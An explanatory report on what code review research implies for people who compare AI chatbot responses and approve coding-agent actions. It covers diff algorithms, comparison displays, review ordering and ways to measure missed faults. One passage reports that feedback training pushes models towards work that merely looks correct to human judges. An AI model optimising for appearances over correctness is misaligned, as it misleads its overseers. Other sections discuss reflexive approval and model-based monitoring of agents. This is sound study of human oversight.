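# What code review research teaches about human comparison of AI responses and agent actions

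## Reviewing code, choosing between AI responses and approving agent actions

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it takes effect. Engineers have done organised code review since the 1970s, and researchers have studied for decades how many faults the readers find and why they miss the rest. AI has since created two similar jobs. One is comparing pairs of answers from a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and picking the better one. The other is supervising AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or buying something on a website. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who does any of these jobs, and an annotator is a reviewer who labels AI responses for training or evaluation.

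In all three tasks, a person reads text on a screen and has to notice what is wrong with it. How much the interface can help depends on the kind of text.

### A pull request from submission to approval

Suppose a web shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 euros, and its owner wants to lower the threshold to 40. A developer changes one line of the program and submits the change as a pull request, which is a set of changes to one or more files that a reviewer checks before it joins the main code. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, the reviewer opens a tab that lists the changed files with a diff of each. A diff is a computed list of the removals and additions that turn one version of a text into another.

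Review tools commonly display a diff in one of two ways. The unified view puts everything in one column, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one:

```
  function deliveryFee(total) {
-   if (total > 50) return 0;
+   if (total >= 40) return 0;
    return 5;
  }
```

The split view sets the old version on the left and the new one on the right, and keeps the unchanged lines level with each other:

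```
  Old version                     |   New version
  function deliveryFee(total) {   |   function deliveryFee(total) {
-   if (total > 50) return 0;     | +   if (total >= 40) return 0;
    return 5;                     |     return 5;
  }                               |   }
```

A careful reader would have a question about even this small diff. The developer lowered the number and also replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", so an order of exactly 40 euros now ships free. The owner may have wanted that, or it may be a mistake. A fault outside the diff would be harder to catch. For example, the checkout page may still advertise free delivery "over 50 euros", and the diff would not show that line because nobody changed it.

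GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*, recommends going through a change one file at a time and marking each file as viewed. The reviewer can comment on a line, propose replacement text that the author can accept with a click, or open the program in an online workspace and run it. The reviewer then submits a general comment, an approval, or a request for changes. A request for changes blocks the pull request only if the project has a rule to that effect, and owners and administrators can merge a pull request (add it to the main code) that nobody has approved. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and whoever assigns a task to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, cannot approve the result.

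Code review often takes more than one pass. Gullstrand Heander (2025), in *Towards Modeling and Improving Human-Centered Code Review*, describes a cycle in which the author answers each comment with new code or an explanation. New code usually gets another review. The cycle ends when the team accepts the change or, rarely, discards it.

### From inspection meetings to web tools

Code review was once a much heavier procedure. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a method from IBM in which about four people met in fixed roles: a moderator, the program's designer, the coder who wrote it and a tester. After an overview and some individual preparation, one member talked the others through every branch of the logic while they looked for errors. They recorded each error but left the repair for later, and the moderator then checked that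 the repairs had been made. Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that. In one trial at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and testing found another eight. Six months of use revealed no more, though these figures exclude any errors that were never detected.

Researchers later began to doubt the value of the inspection meeting. Fagan had reported that reviewers found far fewer errors in private preparation than in the meeting itself. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Votta that found the reverse, with most defects already known before the meeting. It also reports that Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in defect detection between reviews with and without a meeting. Meetings also slowed inspections down. *Expectations,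 Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird) cites Votta's figure that scheduling wasted a fifth of a traditional inspection's duration.

Contributors to open-source projects lived on different continents and could not meet, so they sent each other patches, text files that contain a diff, over mailing lists. Dedicated review tools developed during the same period. ICICLE already had a two-way diff view and review comments in 1990, and Gullstrand Heander complains that today's tools still rely on the same features. Google introduced its internal tool Mondrian in 2006, and GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request popular. Bacchelli and Bird named this kind of review "modern code review" and defined it as informal, tool-based and regular.

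By the mid-2010s, Google's developers were reviewing about 20,000 changes each working day. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a process there built on small changes and a single reviewer. The teams in Fagan's trials read a whole new piece of a program, while a reviewer at Google sees mainly the difference between two versions, so a detection figure from 1976 does not transfer directly to a pull request.

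### Choosing between two AI responses

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the annotator sees two answers side by side. The left one has four plain sentences about blotting, cold water and mild detergent. The right one is twice as long, friendly and neatly laid out under headings, but it recommends chlorine bleach, which destroys wool. Some set-ups allow a tie, a degree of preference or a written reason, but the annotator usually records only one label, left or right.

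The two carpet answers are separate texts, although the screen shows them side by side like the split view of a diff. A split view holds two versions of one text, and most of their lines match. A diff tool would mark nearly every line of the carpet answers as changed, so the bleach would stand out no more than the greeting. To catch it, the annotator has to know something about wool or look it up.

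Developers use such labels to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score, r. They adjust it until the responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula gives each response a 50% chance of winning when their scores are equal. If A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Developers then train the language model itself to produce responses that score highly.

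One annotator's mistake usually has little effect among thousands of other labels, but a mistake that many annotators share changes what the reward model learns. If people regularly choose the longer and friendlier answer and overlook the bleach, the reward model gives higher scores for length and friendliness, and training pushes the language model towards both.

The other main use of these comparisons is ranking models. Leaderboards and in-house tests collect people's choices between two models' responses to the same prompts, fit the same formula with one score per model instead of one per response, and rank the models by score. The ranking reflects what people preferred, which matches the quality of the answers only to the extent that people noticed the faults.

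### An agent session with an approval prompt

The web shop developer now gives the delivery job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a request in ordinary language. The agent searches the files, finds the line and edits it. Before running the project's tests, it stops at an approval prompt, a request that pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses an action.

Anthropic's documentation reproduces such a prompt. Its title is "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), and it shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question whether to proceed. The person can answer yes, answer yes and stop further questions about that command, answer yes and switch to an automatic mode, or answer no. After a yes, the command runs. A no without a comment stops the agent's turn. If the person adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason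 for the refusal and continues working. The answer that stops further questions lasts longest, because Claude Code saves it as a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project.

A reviewer approving an agent's command must judge it against the task and what they expect the command to do, since there are no old and new versions to compare. This can take more knowledge than the approval prompt supplies. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define under that name, so it may be harmless in one project and destructive in another. Reviewing the code later won't necessarily repair a bad approval decision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any mark in the finished code.

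The reviewer can see how the agent arrived at its request by reading the agent trace, which records the agent's messages, commands, tool calls and their results. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the traces of software agents alternate between running commentary in ordinary language and the calls with their results. Agents that operate a web browser may also supply a plan, summaries and screenshots.

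*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys museum tickets. The user can change the plan so that the agent goes to the museum's own website, can take over the browser midway, and must approve the payment. These controls are of little use if the agent has picked the wrong day and the user doesn't notice. The date may well be in the trace, but the user would have to find it among the screenshots.

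### The three tasks side by side

| | Code review | Pairwise comparison | Action approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer compares | The new version of the code with the old one | Two responses to the same prompt | A proposed action with the task the person set |
| Common ancestor | Yes | Usually none | None, except when the action edits an existing file |
| Verdict | Comments, then approval or a request for changes | A choice of one response, sometimes a tie | Allow or refuse |
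| Can the reviewer run or test it? | Yes, before the change joins the main code | Sometimes, if the response contains code or a fact to look up and time allows | Rarely before answering, unless a safe copy of the system exists |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, by restoring the old version; harm done in the meantime may remain | Before training, by deleting the label; afterwards only by further training | An edit, yes; a payment or a leaked secret, often not |

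Real tasks can fit more than one of these columns. When two models each propose a change to the same program, both responses start from the same code, so it makes sense to show the annotator a diff of each against the original. People also often receive an agent's finished work as a pull request.

### Who checks AI work in 2026

Agents became common tools within about a year. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers used them, and a smaller April 2026 follow-up in which 59% did. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 users of coding agents how they check the agents' code and actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The respondents came from LinkedIn and a paid survey panel and described their own habits, so the 61% is not a reliable estimate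 for developers in general, but it does show that some people who review code carefully pay less attention to actions.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports, from public GitHub records, that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written pull requests. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, and Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

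Approval prompts are becoming rarer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. In August 2026, it changed the default for new sessions on several plans so that a second model checks the agent's actions instead of the user. It has since extended that default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. Some customers now let agents work overnight and review the finished pull requests in the morning, so they are again reviewing a diff instead of individual actions.

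The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether the old prompts worked, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive person would have approved just as many. Surveys of habits and counts of reviewed pull requests have the same limit, since they record only how often people review and approve. Anyone who relies on such a check needs to know under what conditions it finds the faults that are there. That requires establishing which defects were present and measuring the detection rate, the share of them that reviewers caught. Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure but can't replace the detection rate, because two annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example by both recommending the bleach.

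## Theory of how differences are computed, displayed and held in mind

The way programs compute a line diff makes it work very well on two versions of one text but fail on two separate AI responses.

### How a program computes a line diff

The usual method of comparing two texts goes back to the Unix program diff, described in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (Hunt and McIlroy, 1976). Hunt and McIlroy designed it to check the changes from one version of a document to the next. The program treats each line as indivisible, so two lines either match exactly or don't match. It finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that both texts contain in the same order, even if other lines come in between. It treats those lines as unchanged and marks the remaining lines of the old text as deletions and the remaining lines of the new text as insertions.

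Hunt and McIlroy give an example in which each letter stands for a line:

```
old:  a b c d e f g
new:  w a b x y z e
```

The longest common subsequence is a, b, e. The diff therefore deletes c, d, f and g and inserts w, x, y and z. In general, if the old text has m lines, the new one has n and they have L lines in common, there are m − L deletions and n − L insertions:

edit count = m + n − 2L

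Here that is 7 + 7 − 6 = 8.

To find L without trying every combination, a program can fill in a table. Let P(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i lines of the old text and the first j lines of the new one. Then:

- P(i, 0) = P(0, j) = 0, because an empty text shares nothing with any other text.
- P(i, j) = 1 + P(i − 1, j − 1) if line i of the old text equals line j of the new one.
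- P(i, j) = the larger of P(i − 1, j) and P(i, j − 1) if they differ.

When two lines match, the program adds one to the best result for the texts without them. When they don't, it leaves out one line or the other, whichever gives the better result. For the delivery-fee function from the web shop, with the old version down the side and the new one along the top, the table comes out like this:

| | (nothing) | `function…` | `if (total >= 40)…` | `return 5;` | `}` |
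|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `function…` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `if (total > 50)…` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `return 5;` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `}` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives L = 3, so the edit count is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 (one line removed and one added). The program traces the path back from that cell to find which three lines stayed the same.

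Filling in the whole table is slow for long files. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) treats finding a diff as finding a route across a grid. A step to the right deletes an old line, a step down inserts a new one, and a diagonal step, possible only where two lines match, keeps a line. The best diff is the route with the fewest deletions and insertions. The algorithm checks how far it can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and stops when it reaches the far corner. This is fast when there are few edits, which Myers expected because "programmers wish to know how they have altered a text file." Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, uses this algorithm by default.

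Several sequences of edits can be equally short, so the same change can have more than one correct diff, some much harder to read than others. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) shows a change that removed two methods (named blocks of code) and added comments to the ones that remained. The usual algorithms produced a confusing diff, and none could produce the clearer one the researchers wanted.

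### Why two AI responses defeat the line diff

If two versions of a ten-line function share nine lines, the edit count is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2, and the reviewer can start with the two marked lines and use the rest as context. If a chatbot independently writes two ten-line answers that share one line, the edit count is 10 + 10 − 2 = 18. The diff marks every line except the shared one, which may well be a stock phrase like "I hope this helps!", so the annotator learns almost nothing from the diff about where to look. If the answers share no lines, the count reaches its maximum of 20.

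A better diff algorithm wouldn't fully solve this, because the diff's marks also lose their meaning. In a pull request, a minus sign means that the author removed a line. When the diff compares two independent answers, nobody has removed anything, and swapping the left and right answers turns every deletion into an insertion.

Unmarked text also means something different in a diff of two AI answers than in a diff of code. People have probably run a program's unchanged lines, and someone may have reviewed them, so there is some reason to trust them, though a fallible one. A sentence that appears in both AI answers has no such history. Two models trained on similar text can repeat the same common error, and two answers from one model are even more likely to.

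The problem disappears when there is a common ancestor. If a user asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, a diff between the letter and the shortened version shows what the chatbot dropped. If two models repair the same program, a diff of each repair against the original is more useful than a diff between the repairs, which would leave out anything both models had broken in the same way.

### What a line diff hides

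Even between true versions, a line diff cannot show that something moved. Suppose a text has lines A, B and C, and the author moves A to the end. The longest common subsequence is B, C, so A appears once as a deletion and once as an insertion. In an example from *CodeMapper* (2025), a print command moved five lines down and the diff showed it as deleted. When a developer moves a whole function, the deletion and insertion may even be in different files (Brito and Valente, 2021, *RAID*).

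If a developer moves a 30-line function, the diff shows 30 removed lines and 30 added ones. The reviewer has to scroll through both blocks, work out that they are the same function, and compare them by eye, and can easily miss a single changed character.

Copying causes a similar problem. *BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a change to the Python tool Black that Git displayed as four deleted and thirteen added lines. The developer had moved a three-line block into one condition and copied it into another, but a reader would have to work that out from the seventeen marked lines.

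The edit count is also a poor guide to importance. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in the delivery rule has an edit count of 2 and changes what some customers pay. Renaming a variable on 200 lines has an edit count of 400 but, if the developer caught every occurrence, doesn't change how the program runs. In prose, deleting the "not" from "do not use bleach on wool" changes one line and reverses the advice, while a rewritten page may give the same advice as before. Many tools also highlight the changed words within a line, which makes the missing "not" easier to see but doesn't mark it as more important than a corrected comma.

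### Syntax trees and move detection

One remedy is to compare the structure of the code instead of its lines. A parser turns each version into a syntax tree, in which a function contains statements and a statement contains expressions. The diff tool then matches parts of the two trees and reports additions, deletions, updates and moves. GumTree, an influential tool of this kind, first looks for identical branches from the top down and then works upwards to match the parts that contain them.

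Diff tools fairly often match the wrong pieces of old and new code. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) cites an earlier comparison in which three leading tools made inaccurate matches in 20% to 36% of file revisions. One cause is a rule that each piece of code can be matched to only one other piece. In one of the paper's examples, a developer replaced two copies of the same code with a single shared method. The diff tool GumTree matched one copy correctly but matched the other to unrelated new code, so a reviewer would have seen an edit that nobody made.

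Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a diff tool that takes into account the rules of Java and common ways of reorganising a program, and checked 988 changes by hand to establish the correct matches. On the 188 changes that reorganised code, their tool produced a perfect diff for 82% and its competitors for 6% to 15%. The same team built the tool and the benchmark, so the exact margin deserves some caution. But the competitors did far better on ordinary bug fixes, producing perfect diffs for roughly 70%. Tree diffs therefore seem least reliable on large reorganisations, where reviewers most need them.

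Lu and colleagues kept the line diff and added a search for moved and copied blocks. Their tool correctly identified about 83% of the moves and copies in artificial edits they generated with known answers. It ignores single-line moves because these produce too many false alarms. A program may contain hundreds of identical closing brackets, and any of them could seem to have moved. The tool would therefore also miss the moved print command in the *CodeMapper* example.

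They also asked five software engineers and five graduate students to rate the output of six tools on 300 changes, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). Their own tool averaged 5.73, plain Git 4.61 and GumTree 4.09, although GumTree's lists of edits were on average less than half as long as Git's. Some of the engineers found GumTree's lists hard to understand, so a shorter list of edits isn't necessarily easier to read. An earlier study had favoured GumTree, but Lu and colleagues suspect that it used simpler changes and that its raters, all researchers, were more used to syntax trees. The ratings measure only how good the diffs looked to people, and nobody counted the faults that the diffs helped to find.

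A false match can do more harm than a missed move, because a reviewer who trusts the match may skip the passage, whereas a missed move leaves the reviewer with extra reading.

### Aligning AI responses by sentence or claim

Lines in different AI responses can't be expected to match exactly, so an alignment tool has to look for passages that serve the same purpose. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups sentences from many responses if they have similar wording and grammar and appear at a similar point in the text. The interface can then show the grouped sentences next to each other and grey out the repeated words. According to the paper, earlier alignment methods were limited to single sentences with a very similar structure.

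Their method benefits because responses to one prompt from the same or similar models tend to follow the same plan. If fifty stories about a lost toy all introduce the hero in the first sentence, position is a good clue to which sentences correspond. Position is a worse clue for the two carpet answers, because one starts with blotting and the other with a friendly paragraph about how common wine stains are.

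A tool could go further and align individual claims. It would split each answer into statements, pair those about the same subject, and label each pair as agreeing or conflicting. "Dab on a mild detergent" and "apply diluted chlorine bleach" would form a pair because both name a cleaning agent, and the bleach would stand out.

This approach can fail at each stage. Splitting can drop a claim's condition, turning "bleach works on white cotton" into "bleach works". Pairing can match claims that only seem to be about the same thing, such as how long to soak the stain and how long to let the carpet dry. If both answers recommend bleach, the tool correctly reports that they agree, but an annotator may easily take this as a sign that they are right.

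### Three ways to display a comparison

Once a program has matched the texts, it has to present the result. A widely used scheme by the visualisation researcher Michael Gleicher and colleagues distinguishes three basic designs. Juxtaposition puts the items side by side, superposition lays them over each other in the same space, and explicit encoding computes the differences and displays them. A designer can combine these designs.

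The split view of a diff is a juxtaposition. The unified view comes closer to superposition, because it prints the shared lines only once. Both views add explicit encoding with colours and plus and minus signs. Two AI responses on an annotator's screen are usually juxtaposed with no marks to show the differences.

Readers have to remember different things in each design. With side-by-side texts, they have to remember a phrase while they find the matching place in the other column. This is easy when the matching lines are level with each other, but hard when the same advice comes in the second sentence on the left and the ninth on the right. Merging the texts brings matching lines closer together, but readers then have to keep track of which version each line belongs to. This works for a few changed lines, but two independent answers merged into one column would be close to unreadable.

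Explicit marks require readers to remember the least, because the program has already done the comparing. But readers then depend on how the program matches parts and what it counts as a difference. They may also stop reading whatever is unmarked.

There is little evidence on which design works best. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (2020) reviewed 127 papers on the three designs and found that researchers used the terms inconsistently and that the lessons were scattered. Only 15 of the papers included quantitative user studies, and those come from information visualisation, where people compare things like charts and networks more often than paragraphs.

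### The working-memory account of review

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, starts from working memory, the part of human memory that stores information briefly while a person processes it. Readers need it, for instance, to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to. It holds only a small number of separate items, which may explain why a few centimetres of screen matter. People get around the limit by chunking, or combining several items into one, as a practised programmer does when reading five familiar lines as "sorts the list".

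Cognitive load is the burden that a task places on working memory. It depends partly on the task, because mentally adding long numbers is harder than adding short ones, and partly on the person, because an older student can add numbers that a small child can't. A review tool can't enlarge anyone's working memory, but it can do some of the storing and searching for the reviewer.

The account applies especially to delocalised defects, which a reviewer can find only, or far more easily, by combining knowledge of several places in the code. Baum and colleagues planted one in a small change to a text editor that let users rearrange the columns of a file list. The definition and the call were in different files:

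```
columnMoved(int from, int to)                     (definition)
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())     (call)
```

The call passes the two positions in the wrong order. Each line looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to remember the order in the definition while reading the call, or go back and check. The same change also contains two mistakes in the limits the program checks before moving a column. Those are local defects, because a careful reader can find them without leaving the method.

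The carpet answers could also contain a delocalised fault. If the introduction says the carpet must never get soaked and step seven says to pour on a bucket of water, the reader has to connect two distant sentences. In an agent session, the command may be at the bottom of the screen and the instruction it violates forty steps earlier in the trace.

Baum and Schneider, in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, conclude that tools should relieve reviewers of more of this load. Many of the 24 professionals they interviewed, from 19 companies, complained about large changes that were hard to understand. Baum and Schneider would leave changes at their "smallest natural size" and give reviewers more help with the big ones. They wouldn't make every change tiny, because a fragment may not make sense by itself and each extra review adds overhead.

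Other researchers think that reviewers find more when a method forces them to work actively or to read with strict discipline. In that case, making the task easier could do harm. Similarly, in ordinary reading, knowledgeable readers sometimes learn more from a less coherent text, presumably because they have to think harder. Baum and colleagues leave open which account is right and in which situations.

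### Six principles for ordering a change

The order in which a review tool presents the parts of a change is one of the easiest things to improve. Most tools list files alphabetically, which separates related code when the file names start with different letters. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli looked for a better order. They interviewed 12 developers, who sorted printed pieces of a change into the order they thought best, surveyed 201 reviewers, and examined the logs of 292 reviews at one company. Reviewers there began with the first file on the list in 53% of reviews, and 37% of their moves between files went to the next one on the list, so the tool's order influenced the order in which they read.

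From this material they derived six principles:

1. Put related parts of the change as close together as possible.
2. Give information before the reader needs it.
3. If these two principles conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat closely related parts as one unit, then group and order the units in the same way.
5. Two parts are closest when both are "visible on the screen at the same time."
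6. Follow rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

Their survey illustrates the conflict between the first two principles with a change to three methods called green, blue and purple. Green provides data that blue uses. Purple is in the same package as green but has no other connection to either.

| Reading order | Are green and blue together? | Does green come before blue? |
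|---|---|---|
| green, blue, purple | Yes | Yes |
| blue, green, purple | Yes | No |
| green, purple, blue | No | Yes |

The top order in the table satisfies both principles. In the data-flow version of the question, 67 of 75 respondents preferred an order that kept green and blue together, and four preferred one that didn't. When respondents had to choose between the other two orders, 57 of 74 chose blue, green, purple and 12 chose green, purple, blue. Most of them therefore minded reading blue too early less than having purple between green and blue.

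It hardly mattered whether one or two unrelated parts separated two related ones. With one in between, 85 of 113 respondents rated the order as of little or no use, and with two, 82 did. The formal theory by Baum and colleagues therefore counts related parts as close only if they are direct neighbours. One order is better than another if it keeps together all the groups that the other does and at least one more. If both keep the same groups together, the better order is the one whose groups run in the preferred direction. Each group is then treated as a single unit, and the comparison repeats at the next level.

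By design, the theory leaves many pairs of orders unranked. For example, purple, green, blue keeps the pair together as well as green, blue, purple does, and there is no evidence about which is better. The researchers also could not settle whether a method should come before or after the code that calls it. In the survey, 111 of 130 respondents rated an order that starts with the called method among the best, but many of the interviewed developers preferred to start with the caller.

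All of this describes what developers believe helps them. The researchers say they assumed experienced developers can tell a good order from a bad one, and they tested the theory in a later experiment.

Baum suggests in *BBS Ordering Principles* that the same rules probably apply to reading in many other areas. They transfer quite naturally to an approval prompt. If an agent asks to run `npm test`, the second and fifth principles imply that the prompt should also show the script this command runs, because the person needs it to answer. The first principle is harder to apply to two AI responses, because someone has to work out which passages are related before a tool can put them together.

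### Judging things together or one at a time

Working memory explains why people overlook something, but not why they give too much or too little weight to a feature they notice. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed the evaluability hypothesis, that some features are hard to judge without something to compare them with. In his best-known example, people made offers for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the larger one.

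Showing options together therefore shifts weight towards features that are easy to compare. This is an improvement if those features matter, as the number of entries does in a dictionary. With AI responses, it could help or hurt. An annotator who sees one answer may not know whether five safety warnings are many or few, and a second answer with none makes the five look thorough. But length and neat formatting are also easy to compare, so they may gain weight too. The bleach gains no weight, because an annotator who knows nothing about wool can't judge it whether the answers are shown alone or together.

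The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman studied which differences people notice. In their theory of structural alignment, people compare two things by matching up their parts. A car has four wheels and a motorcycle has two, which is an alignable difference because both have wheels. Seat belts are a non-alignable difference because a car has them and nothing on a motorcycle corresponds to them. In experiments published in 1994, people found it easier to list differences between similar things than between dissimilar ones, and alignable differences came to mind more readily than non-alignable ones.

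In the carpet example, the difference between "use cold water" and "use hot water" is alignable, and most readers would catch it. A dangerous extra step in only one answer has no counterpart in the other, so a reader comparing the answers point by point may miss it. A warning missing from both answers is even harder to notice.

A comparison of two answers leaves out the faults they share. Suppose answer A contains faults 1 and 2, and answer B contains faults 2 and 3. A perfect display of the differences would mark faults 1 and 3 but not fault 2. The annotator can still choose the better answer correctly, because fault 2 counts equally against both. But the reward model learns nothing about fault 2 from that label, and if most pairs share the fault, training is unlikely to remove it. For the same reason, code reviewers can miss faults in unchanged lines, such as the checkout page's outdated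 promise of free delivery "over 50 euros".

### What the theories predict

Together these theories make several predictions that an experiment can test:

- Marking the differences line by line should help with two versions of a text and hardly at all with independent AI responses. Alignment by sentence or claim should help with both, as long as most of the matches are right.
- Reviewers should find more of the faults inside marked passages and may find fewer of those outside them, so a tool could improve the detection rate for one kind of fault and lower it for another.
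- Larger changes and poor ordering should hurt the detection of delocalised defects more than that of local ones, and people with a large working memory should have an advantage mainly with the delocalised kind.
- An order that is better by the six principles should never lead to fewer defects found per hour or to a lower detection rate, and in some cases it should lead to more defects per hour. If reviewers need to struggle a little to stay alert, the better order could instead make them miss more.
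- People should sometimes prefer answer A when they rate the answers separately and answer B when they see them together, especially if B is ahead on something easy to compare, such as length.
- Side-by-side display should help people find contradictions between two answers. Reading each answer by itself should do better for faults that both share and for faults with no counterpart.

The last prediction means that the choice of faults in an experiment can favour either display. The side-by-side display should do better if the researchers plant only contradictions, but it should lose its advantage or do worse if they plant the same error in both answers.

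## Ways to measure what reviewers miss

A reviewer who leaves three comments on a pull request may have found all three of its defects, or three of thirty. The review looks the same either way, because a missed defect leaves no comment. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) faced this problem in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, which studied 88 inspections at the telephone equipment maker Lucent. They wanted the detection rate, the share of defects that reviewers found, but nobody knew how many defects the code contained. They could count the defects found per thousand lines, but a low count can mean either careless reviewers or good code.

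### Detection rate, efficiency and false alarms

The detection rate doesn't account for time, so researchers also measure efficiency, the number of defects found per hour. Suppose a change contains ten defects. Anna finds six in two hours and Ben finds four in half an hour. Anna has the higher detection rate (60% against 40%), but Ben is more efficient (eight defects an hour against three). *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) therefore advises researchers to define "better" before an experiment starts.

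Neither measure penalises false alarms, which are reports of faults that don't exist. A reviewer who objects to every line will find every fault. The false alarm rate is the share of faultless items that a reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. When faults are rare, a reviewer can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sentences are false, and an annotator flags eight of those plus 5% of the true ones. The false alarm rate is only 5%, but about six out of seven flags are wrong.

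*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives an example of how much the false alarm rate matters. AI auditors read 260 Python programs, which hidden tests had sorted into 110 defective and 150 correct. One auditor caught 30.0% of the defective programs in eight readings and wrongly blocked 16.0% of the correct ones. A stronger model caught about 4% and wrongly blocked 3.3%. The ranking depended on how serious an objection had to be to count. When Dong counted every remark instead of only those serious enough to block a program, the stronger model caught more of the defective programs, 59.1% against 34.5%, but also raised more false alarms.

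### Planting faults

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss is to plant a known number of defects in a text and count how many the reviewers report. If experimenters plant 20 defects and the reviewers report 12 of them, the detection rate for those defects is 60%.

In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed using planted faults to estimate the natural ones as well. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe the idea, which amounts to this formula:

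natural faults present ≈ natural faults found × planted faults / planted faults found

If testers find 10 of 20 planted faults and also six natural ones, the formula gives an estimate of 12 natural faults in total. The estimate depends on both kinds being equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from the 1980s that planted faults are much easier to find. If the testers found half of the planted faults but only a quarter of the natural ones, there were 24 natural faults, twice the estimate.

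There is a further reason to expect planted faults in AI-written work to be too easy to find. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), training on human feedback pushes a model towards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people overlook. Errors that an experimenter plants haven't gone through that selection.

Planted faults can also be too hard, because experimenters often adjust them until the test is difficult enough. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was far too easy, so Litvak made some errors by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. A set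 with more deletions would probably have produced lower scores, and nobody knows which mix would match the errors in real papers.

The size of the planted errors also affects how many reviewers catch. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted wrong scores in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and asked 12 experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so the choice of error size alone could have nearly doubled the measured catch rate.

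Which reviewer catches more errors can depend on the kind of error. In another of Dong's experiments, an automatic check compared the numbers in scientific reports with their source files. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their sources and none of the 25 in which the report and the sources contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

Experimenters can make planted faults more realistic by reusing mistakes that people really made. In two of the documents that Briand and colleagues studied, the experimenters put back errors that the documents' own developers had made while writing them. Experimenters also need to check the supposedly clean material. Dong found that some of the auditor's "false alarms" were real defects, accidentally introduced when the clean items were constructed.

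To apply seeding to AI responses, experimenters could add the bleach to a sound answer about the wine stain and ask annotators to mark anything wrong. The measured detection rate can then correct a count of errors in ordinary answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) does this with an automatic detector of false statements:

true number of errors ≈ number flagged × precision / detection rate

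If annotators flag 60 sentences, 80% of their flags are right and they normally catch half of all errors, the estimated total is 60 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 96 errors. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the errors in the test resemble those in the ordinary answers.

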